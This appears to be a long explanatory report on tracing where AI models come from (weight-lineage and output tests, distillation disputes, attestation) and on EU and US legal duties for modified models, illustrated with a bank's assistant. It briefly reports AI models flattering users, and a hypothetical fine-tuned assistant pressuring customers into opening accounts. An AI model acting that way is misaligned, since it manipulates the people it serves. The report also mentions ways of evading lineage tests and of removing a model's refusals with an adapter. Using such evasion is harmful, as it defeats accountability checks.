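An AI bill of materials puts such information into a form that software can read. It lists a model's components, such as its parent, datasets and licences, much as a software bill of materials lists the libraries in a program. CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats for software inventories, have begun to include fields for AI. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated AI bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100.

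Even that score overstates how complete the lists are, because 20 of the 100 points are for basic fields that the generator filled in for every model. On average, the lists covered only 19.5% of the model-card category, which includes limitations and evaluation results, and about 39% named any dataset. The score also counts only whether a field has an entry, so false entries count as much as true ones.

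A useful list for the bank's assistant would also give the versions of its adapter, transcripts and system prompt. Many banks couldn't produce such a list quickly. *Your Model Is a Dependency* (Soto Valero, 2026) cites a benchmark of 26 systemically important banks, fewer than half of which had a central, tool-based inventory of their AI systems.

### Testing weights for a common origin

Suppose the bank published its weights and claimed to have trained the model from scratch. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for such claims. Training from scratch starts with random weights, so the test's null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights.

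The test relies on the order of the hidden units, the separate components inside a layer. This order is arbitrary, so the 17th unit in one model has no reason to resemble the 17th unit in a model that someone trained separately. Fine-tuning changes the units a little but leaves them in place. The test pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total cosine similarity of their weights is as high as possible. If π(i) is the partner of unit i and the layer has h units, the agreement between the two orders is

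r = 1 − 6 Σᵢ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

With four units, r is 1 if every unit's partner has the same position, and 0.8 if the first two are swapped. For independent models, all 24 possible pairings are equally likely, so the probability that r is 1 is 1/24. With thousands of units, even moderate agreement is extremely unlikely to occur by chance. The test converts r into a p-value for each layer and combines the p-values into one.

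Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values, even when one model had started as a copy of Llama 2 and then trained on another 750 billion tokens. The test also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was related to Llama 2 70B. Two models trained in the same way on the same data, but from different random starts, correctly appeared independent.

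Anyone can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units and their connections after fine-tuning, which keeps the model's answers the same but means the units no longer line up. Zhu and colleagues built a second test for layers in which two matrices feed each hidden unit. To keep the answers the same, a shuffle has to reorder the rows of both matrices in the same way. The second test pairs the units once using each matrix, then checks whether the two pairings agree. It still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained a layer from scratch, and it identified the layers that Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in a smaller model. The theory doesn't guarantee that this test's p-values are valid, but they were distributed as valid p-values should be on 141 pairs of independent models.

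Ordinary modifications weaken the traces only slightly. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compared three GPT-2 models with altered copies, using a score that is near 1 for close descendants. The average score was 0.999 for copies with compressed weights, 0.998 for copies with a merged LoRA adapter, and 0.980 for copies fine-tuned for one pass through the data. It fell to 0.937 for copies with 30% to 70% of their weights deleted.

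These tests can also require little data. Bin Adil and Aamir download only 100 to 300 megabytes of a roughly 15-gigabyte model. Their tool identified the parent of all 13 models in the main test and gave no false matches in 107 unrelated pairings. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as about 79%, and the false positive rate as high as about 3%.

The same samples can reveal the proportions of a merge, a model whose maker has combined the weights of several others. If y contains sampled weights from the merged model and xᵢ the corresponding weights from parent i, then

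y ≈ Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ  with  Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

and the tool finds the proportions αᵢ that fit best. For a merge with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it found 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the investigator has to name the possible parents, and the proportions mean little if the list omits one. The tool also found no match for a model whose makers had added layers. Certain rotations of the weights defeat most of its measurements, and Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that it would resist a determined attacker.

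They built it partly because of a dispute in July 2025. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's. The group's analysis then disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could repeat it. The correlation looks suspicious, but the typical range for unrelated models doesn't show how often two of them would reach 0.927 by chance.

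### Which model came first

A test for common origin gives the same result for a parent and its child as for two models fine-tuned from the same parent. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to infer which model is the parent by using a third model from the same family, the witness. For models A and B and witness W, the method computes the cosine similarity between the weight changes from A to B and from A to W, then between those from B to A and from B to W. The starting model that gives the lower similarity is probably the parent.

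For example, suppose the parent is at (0, 0) and two fine-tuned models are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The changes from the parent to the two models are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Starting from the model at (1, 0) instead, the change to the parent is (−1, 0) and the change to the other model is (−1, 1), so their cosine is 0.71. These changes point in similar directions because both include undoing the first model's fine-tuning.

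The method gave the right direction for 95.3% of decisions on 176 language models from 16 families. It can fail if two developers fine-tuned the same parent on similar data, because their changes to the parent are then no longer close to perpendicular. Li, Zeng and colleagues took the correct answers from Hugging Face's documentation, so some of the method's apparent mistakes may be errors in that documentation.

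The direction of descent matters when someone claims credit for another developer's model. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) considers a claimant who copies a close relative, such as a model's grandparent, and presents it as the parent. Because the two models are related, a test that checks only for common origin would support the false claim.

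### Evidence from answers alone

The bank's customers and the regulator can't download its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, need only the most likely next token for each of T prompts. For a suspected parent f and a modified model g, they compute the share of prompts on which the two agree:

μ = (1/T) Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)]

The bracket equals 1 if the models agree and 0 otherwise. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the researchers compute the same share for a set of control models. They conclude that g came from f only if f agrees with g significantly more often than every control does. Suppose the bank's assistant agrees with the suspected parent on 50% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 44%. A difference this large, about 2.7 standard errors, would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time.

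On two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the reported parents were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the true relationships. Using more prompts uncovered more of these relationships but made the reports less accurate, because the test began to pick up similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct reports fell to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on the other. A coding model may agree with another coding model far more often than with general models, so an investigator needs controls from the same field. Heavy fine-tuning can hide a true parent, and a provider who knows the method could deliberately alter the outputs.

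Li, Zeng and colleagues ran the same test on their own models. Their percentages correspond to 146 of 160 true relationships found and one false report among 2,400 unrelated pairings. Even a low false-positive rate can add up when a platform checks each new model against many possible parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) found this problem in existing methods that flag a model after any single match.

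A system prompt makes tracing harder still, because it changes a model's answers without changing its weights. *Stemma* (2026) tests whether two systems have related underlying models even when their deployment settings differ. The investigator needs token scores from the suspected parent but only text from the other system. The regulator could get both if the bank started from an open-weight model. The method assumes that the provider doesn't know the specific test prompts.

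Good records can also make inference stronger. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the fact that models remember text from late in their training better than text from early on. If a developer shuffled the training data at random, an unrelated model should not systematically assign higher probability to the later texts, so a model that does was probably derived from the developer's. Unlike in ordinary membership inference, the resulting p-value doesn't depend on what the texts contain. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, it was about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases. However, only someone with the original training order can run the test.

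### Distillation and the dispute of September 2026

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on answers from a teacher model. If the student started from its own random weights, it shares none with the teacher. Zhu and colleagues count such a pair as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir consider that no test of weights can detect distillation. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights, which excludes such students.

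On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. China dismissed the claims the next day, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July.

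EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* adds that Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against its Claude models to seven laboratories based in China, and that these disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI.

An American provider can tell from its logs that a group of linked accounts collected millions of answers. To show that a company trained on those answers, an investigator would need the company's training records or some trace in its models. Similar answers are weak evidence, because the public web now contains a lot of chatbot text, which any developer may have trained on. A watermark in the teacher model's answers would be better evidence. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which models learned to produce watermarked text, but further fine-tuning weakened the watermark.

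Measuring how much the answers helped would require training the same model without them, which only the accused company could do. So the published weights of models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can't settle the dispute, although they would be enough to test whether one open-weight model came from another.

### Proving what a developer trained and what it runs

Hardware can make some training records harder to forge. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program and signs a statement, called an attestation, of what it ran. Erfan and colleagues describe several research systems that rely on attestations or similar records. AIBoMGen produces a signed bill of materials during training that includes hashes of the datasets. AICert produces a hardware-backed proof that links the training settings and dataset hashes to the resulting model.

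Another approach is to repeat parts of the training. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed protocols for "proof of training data". The developer saves the data order, settings and intermediate versions of the weights, and a verifier retrains from one saved version to check that it leads to the next. The verifier can also test whether the model had briefly memorised the data it had supposedly just been trained on.

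Either method can link a model to a particular dataset, but neither shows where the data came from. To show that it had not distilled a rival's model, a company would have to let someone who could recognise that model's answers inspect the dataset.

Even a perfect training record leaves open whether customers are using the model that an auditor tested. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, proposed a remedy in August. Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, objects that a model can change from one day to the next while its name stays the same. The proposal has three steps:

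- The developer includes a hash of each deployed version in its name and runs it in a way that always gives the same output for the same input.
- The developer runs the published safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, which records the complete transcripts and attests to them.
- The developer deposits a copy of the deployed system, to be made public on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models exceed it on every tracked risk.

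A hash in a name proves little by itself, because a dishonest provider could display one model's hash and run another. Once the deposited copy is released, anyone could detect this by checking its hash and replaying old questions, but only if users have kept the answers they received. For the period before the release, Tang suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that could show that the model with a given hash produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, so a provider might offer it only for samples. The auditor should choose those samples, because otherwise the provider could run the right model only when it expects to give a proof.

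The hash also has to cover more than the weights. If the bank rewrote its system prompt, a hash of θ′ would stay the same while customers got different answers. API drift tests might detect the change, but they couldn't show which version had been running.

### A record that would let an outsider rebuild the assistant

Legal duties may already oblige the bank to keep some records. To let an outsider rebuild its assistant, it would need to keep all of the following:

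- the original model's name and version, with hashes of its weights, tokenizer and configuration files
- the transcripts exactly as the training program read them, the scripts that selected or rewrote them, and any instruction placed before each example
- the training code, software versions, type of hardware, learning rate, adapter settings, random seed and order of the examples
- the trained adapter as a separate file, along with the final weights
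- every version of the system prompt, with the dates of use and the assembled text from each conversation
- dated copies of the document store, tool definitions and output filter
- the temperature and other sampling settings, and the version of the program that runs the model

The regulator could then check the bank's account in stages. It would download the original model, compare its hash with the bank's record and add the adapter. If it used the same arithmetic as the bank, the result should have the same hash as the final weights. A match would confirm the base model and the weight difference without repeating any training.

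To check that the adapter came from the transcripts, the regulator would have to repeat the fine-tuning. Small rounding differences between machines can add up, so the new weights probably wouldn't match exactly. Two repeat runs would show how much variation to expect. The regulator could also replay stored conversations with the recorded prompt and documents, and compare the new answers with the stored ones.

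The bank should sign this record when it deploys each version and immediately give the regulator a hash of it. Otherwise the bank could produce a more favorable record after a complaint. The transcripts contain customers' private information, so the regulator might read them while the public sees only their hash.

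## Who is responsible for a modified model

A complete record shows which party made each change to the bank's assistant, but not whether the change gives that party a legal duty to anyone. That depends on whether the law treats the result as a new model, a new system or the same product with different settings.

### What each party controls

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the AI systems that companies build from them. The provider of a model or system is, roughly, whoever develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. A deployer uses a system in its own work. One company can have several of these roles. The bank modified a model, built a system around it and now runs that system, so it is a downstream modifier, a system provider and a deployer.

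| Role | Controls | Often can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Original provider | Original training and licence; for a hosted model, also its updates | How others modify and use the model |
| Downstream modifier | Fine-tuning data, settings and the new weights | The original training data |
| Deployer | System prompt, documents, tools and filters | The fine-tuning data, if another company supplied the model |
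| User | Their own messages | Almost everything else |

The roles are less clear when a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, because the customer chooses the data but the provider keeps the weights. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) leave such cases to individual assessment and suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor.

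Under these guidelines, further training by the original provider never creates a new model, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users therefore counts as a later stage of the same model, and the provider's duties still apply.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act mentions that others may fine-tune such a model into a new one, but doesn't specify when they take on these duties. In July 2025, the European Commission took the view that whoever modifies another provider's model becomes a provider only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk".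 Systemic risk here means the large-scale risks of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is one of these models.

As an indication of a significant change, the Commission uses training compute:

compute for the modification > ⅓ × compute for the original model

A modifier who doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model was trained with uses a fallback threshold. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². Most models in each class took more compute than the 10²⁵ or 10²³ FLOP used for that class, so the fallback is usually stricter than a third of the model's actual training compute.

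The new provider's duties cover only the modification. The provider must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and content summary need to cover only the data it added. The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The new provider must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks.

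A company that keeps the weights private may still have these duties. Under the guidelines, a model used only internally counts as on the market if the internal process is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt. A bank that never published its weights could still be a model provider if its modification were large enough.

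### The sums for one fine-tune

Suppose the bank began with a model of 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned it on 3 million tokens from selected transcripts. The guidelines allow the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token:

original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

threshold: 7.2 × 10²³ / 3 = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP

fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

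The threshold is about 1.7 million times the compute the bank used for fine-tuning. To reach it, the bank would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, or about 17 billion conversations of 300 tokens each. Even the fallback figure is about 230,000 times what the bank used. A new system prompt takes no training compute, however much it changes the model's answers.

The Commission's spring 2025 draft proposed a lower threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, regardless of the original model, according to the law firm MHC's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. That is less than a seventieth of the final threshold for this model, but the bank's fine-tuning would still have been more than 20,000 times too small to reach it.

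Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines also leave unclear whether several modifications count together, and advises companies to keep a running total. At one such fine-tune a month, the bank would need more than 100,000 years to reach the threshold.

### Compute as a measure of change

Fine-tuning on this scale can cause emergent misalignment, so a compute threshold misses some large changes in behaviour. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), a group of compliance professionals, make this criticism in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* and add that modifiers may struggle to estimate the original compute without the provider's help. They report that people raised these limitations during the Commission's consultation and that its AI Office acknowledged them.

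Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg instead classify modifications by type. Fine-tuning, distillation, changes to a model's architecture and jailbreaking by altering its parameters can be substantial, while retrieval, custom instructions and settings such as temperature usually aren't. This approach would include the bank's fine-tuning, but it could underrate the effect of prompts. xAI attributed the Grok incidents of May and July 2025 to changes in such instructions.

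The same article describes Unique AI, a Swiss company that sells software agents to banks and insurers for work such as investment research and identity checks. It builds them using prompts and retrieval, without altering the underlying models. After taking legal advice, the company concluded that the duties of a model provider stay with the companies upstream, and that it is only a distributor for most clients.

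The Commission's reasons for using compute are mainly practical. Compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in a single figure that a company can estimate fairly easily. Because the threshold is relative, it doesn't discourage people from modifying small models, which take less compute to modify. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the threshold today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. In its FAQ, the Commission says the high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden.

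A threshold based on behaviour would be hard to apply. A model's measured misalignment depends on the questions asked, so the modifier's legal status would depend on them too. The modifier would also learn that status only after training and testing the model. Becoming the provider of a model without systemic risk brings duties about documentation and copyright, but no duty to test for harmful behaviour. Lowering the threshold would therefore produce more documentation of fine-tuning data, which would help auditors trace a fault but might not prevent one.

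The criticism is much stronger for models with systemic risk. An adapter that takes little compute to train could remove the refusals from a powerful open-weight model, and that could change its risks far more than a large amount of harmless training would. The Commission's general test could cover this case, since the one-third figure is only an indication. But according to its FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed a third. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

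When a modification falls below the threshold, someone still has to keep the model's documentation accurate. Orrick concludes that this duty implicitly stays with the original provider, except perhaps where the modifier markets the model under its own name. That could work for a hosted model, whose provider knows its customers, but it makes little sense for an open-weight model, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider anything.

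### What the EU can enforce in December 2026

The European Commission promised to review the guidelines as it gained experience. In late August 2026, its page for them still had only the July 2025 text, so the one-third criterion appears to be current. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

Model providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

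Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Endal and colleagues point out that someone who substantially modifies an older model might therefore have to comply before its original provider does. Providers of open-weight models without systemic risk can be exempt from supplying technical documentation if their licence is free enough, though they still have to publish the summary of training content. The bank may therefore have no legal right to detailed information about the model it started from.

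### High-risk systems

The rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for, not on compute. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk use. An assistant that answers questions about overdrafts is not on that list. If the bank rewrote the system prompt so that the assistant also rated applicants' creditworthiness, the bank would have a high-risk system without having trained anything.

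A system that is already high-risk can also change so much that the law treats it as new. Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. Whoever makes such a change becomes the provider and has to carry out a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists changes that could qualify, including fine-tuning on different data, system prompts that unlock new capabilities, and reconfigured filters.

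Because planned changes don't count as substantial modifications, providers have a reason to describe the system broadly in the first assessment. Schnurr's example is a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. If the retailer also uses it to choose employees for promotion, adds attendance records and has it analyse video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. It is unclear whether the same is true if the retailer only retrains the tool every year on recent applications or lowers the cut-off for its shortlist, although either change could affect who gets a job.

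A system's risk can change even when no one modifies it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one company's risk score to set the alarm thresholds in a second company's monitoring system. The first company recalibrates its score, which improves its own system, but the monitoring system may then miss patients whose condition is getting worse. Neither company has necessarily made a substantial modification, even though the combination has become less safe.

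Several small updates can add up to a substantial change over time. Schnurr suggests that regulators consider checking for this periodically, and weighs this against the extra burden on companies. He generally favours keeping routine updates outside the regime. His paper comes from CERRE, a think tank that received support or input for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Those members would benefit from keeping routine updates outside the regime. The paper states that the views are his own.

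The original provider must help a new provider with information and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. But Schnurr finds no direct duty on the modifier to tell the original provider about the change.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, they begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The duties were postponed partly because European standards bodies had missed their deadlines. These bodies published the first relevant standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

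### American rules

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also uses a compute threshold. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer. The 8-billion-parameter model above used about 1/140 of that. A company that made a small change to someone else's much larger model wouldn't become a frontier developer either, because it wouldn't have used that much compute itself.

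A developer covered by the law must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide which modifications count as substantial. These developers choose the test themselves, but outsiders can read it and object if a major update is released without a report. The law has no separate rule for system prompts.

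Under Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, a company that deliberately changed an AI system would have been responsible as a developer if the change created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. This risk-based test could cover a prompt as well as a fine-tune. The legislature postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect, so it offers an example of how to write such a test but little evidence of how one works in practice.

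Federal procurement rules focus more on prompts. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Vendors may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and agencies should avoid demanding the weights where practical. The contract terms apply to the model the agency buys, so a contractor that fine-tuned another company's model would be responsible for the result.

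The order covers only government purchases and one kind of bias, so it wouldn't help the bank's customers. Financial regulators could help them with a similar rule requiring banks to disclose commercial instructions in their system prompts. The line about the savings account would then be public, but sales talk that the model learned from the transcripts would remain hidden.

### Duties without evidence

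A party can have a clear legal duty and still be unable to explain what happened. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (published by the privacy association IAPP, November 2026), Jankov and Piernot argue that EU law is getting better at identifying who bears the duty, but that other parties often hold the evidence. In one of their examples, a lender declines an application because of an AI-assisted credit score. The lender has to explain the decision, but a software supplier, a cloud service and the model's developer may each hold part of the evidence.

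They also report that companies often log the inputs and outputs of an AI service but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or settings. If the bank kept only conversation transcripts, it could prove that its assistant gave bad advice in March, but after two prompt changes and a new fine-tune, it might not be able to find out why.

Contracts can give some of this evidence to the party that needs it. Orrick recommends that model providers require licensees to report modifications, supply documentation and accept audits. Providers can also restrict fine-tuning and require licensees to reimburse any fines caused by the licensees' breaches. A bank that rents a hosted model needs commitments from the provider, such as notice before an update, the option to stay on a fixed version and access to the old version for investigations.

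Such contract terms are harder to add to open-weight models. A provider can lose its exemption from the documentation duties if its licence restricts modification, although the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions for safety. For any model, a contract can only give access to evidence that somebody recorded, so a right to audit is little use if the supplier deleted the old weights.

EU product liability law gives companies a stronger reason to keep records. Under a directive that covers products supplied after 9 December 2026, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't. The directive applies to software, and treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control as a manufacturer. It covers injury, property damage and loss of data but not purely financial losses, so a customer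 who lost money by choosing the wrong savings account couldn't claim under it.

### Approval and retesting

Before anyone changes the assistant, the bank needs to decide who may approve the change and which tests must come first. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) explains the four responsibilities in the EU's voluntary code for model providers: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This part of the code concerns models with systemic risk, but the bank could divide the work in the same way. The head of customer service would own the risk of a new prompt, a risk team would test the prompt, internal auditors would check that the process worked, and a board committee would oversee all of them.

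The bank's deployment software should block any prompt, adapter or document store that lacks the required approvals, because people can bypass a written rule, as someone did with xAI's review process. The software should check the full text assembled for the model as well as the prompt file. Each stored answer should have a version number linked to the approved change, the people who approved it and the test results.

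The amount of retesting should depend on what the change could affect. A reasonable scheme for the bank would be:

| Change | Tests before release |
|---|---|
| Different base model | All tests again, including those for the existing prompt |
| New fine-tuning data or settings | Harmful and harmless requests, unrelated subjects, and obedience to the system prompt |
| New wording in the system prompt | Questions that the new lines concern, attempts to override them, and a sample of other questions |
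| New documents or tools | Questions that bring them into the context |
| Update by a hosted provider | All tests, compared with stored results from the old version |
| New use, such as rating loan applicants | A legal review first, then tests designed for that use |

The bank should compare each version with the last one it tested fully, as well as with the previous version. Suppose its rule allows an update to lower the share of correct answers about fees by up to one percentage point. If the bank compared each version only with the previous one, ten updates that each lowered the share by 0.8 points would all pass, although the total drop would be 8 points. If it also compared each version with the last fully tested one, the second update would fail, because the total drop would be 1.6 points.

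Emergencies need a different rule, because a week of tests before OpenAI's emergency prompt edit for GPT-4o would have prolonged the harm. The bank could let the employee on duty restore any earlier version that had passed its tests, with a review the next day. A new emergency prompt would need at least a second person and a short test, since it could introduce another fault.

### Who answers for the bank's assistant

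The bank is the obvious party for the customer to hold responsible, wherever the fault lies. The Commission's guidelines don't deal with liability, so it depends mostly on contract, consumer and financial law. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a bank that blamed its assistant, or the assistant's base model, would probably also be held responsible.

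The source of the fault matters more for who bears the final cost and who has to fix it:

- **The base model.** Suppose the assistant gives wrong tax advice, and the original model gives the same advice without the bank's changes. The developer answers to the Commission for its own duties as a provider, but those duties don't guarantee correct answers. Open-weight licences commonly disclaim any warranty, so the bank would probably bear the cost. With a hosted model, it might recover some of it under the contract.
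- **The transcripts.** If the assistant is pushy because staff were pushy, the bank is responsible. It chose the data and trained the model. The tiny amount of compute spares it the duties of a model provider, but not its duties to customers. If it hired a contractor to select the transcripts, it might have a claim against the contractor.
- **The system prompt.** The bank is responsible for the instruction about the savings account, even if one employee added it without permission. That employee may face consequences inside the bank, but the bank decided how easily one person could change the prompt. If a hosted provider's own prompt caused the fault, the bank would need the provider's records to prove it.

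Some faults arise only from a combination of changes. Suppose the original model handles the savings instruction sensibly and the fine-tuned model is polite without it, but the fine-tuned model pressures customers into opening accounts when given the instruction. The original developer never saw the transcripts or the prompt. The employee who wrote the prompt may have tested it only on the original model. The bank is the hardest to excuse, because it chose to combine the two changes and could have tested them together.
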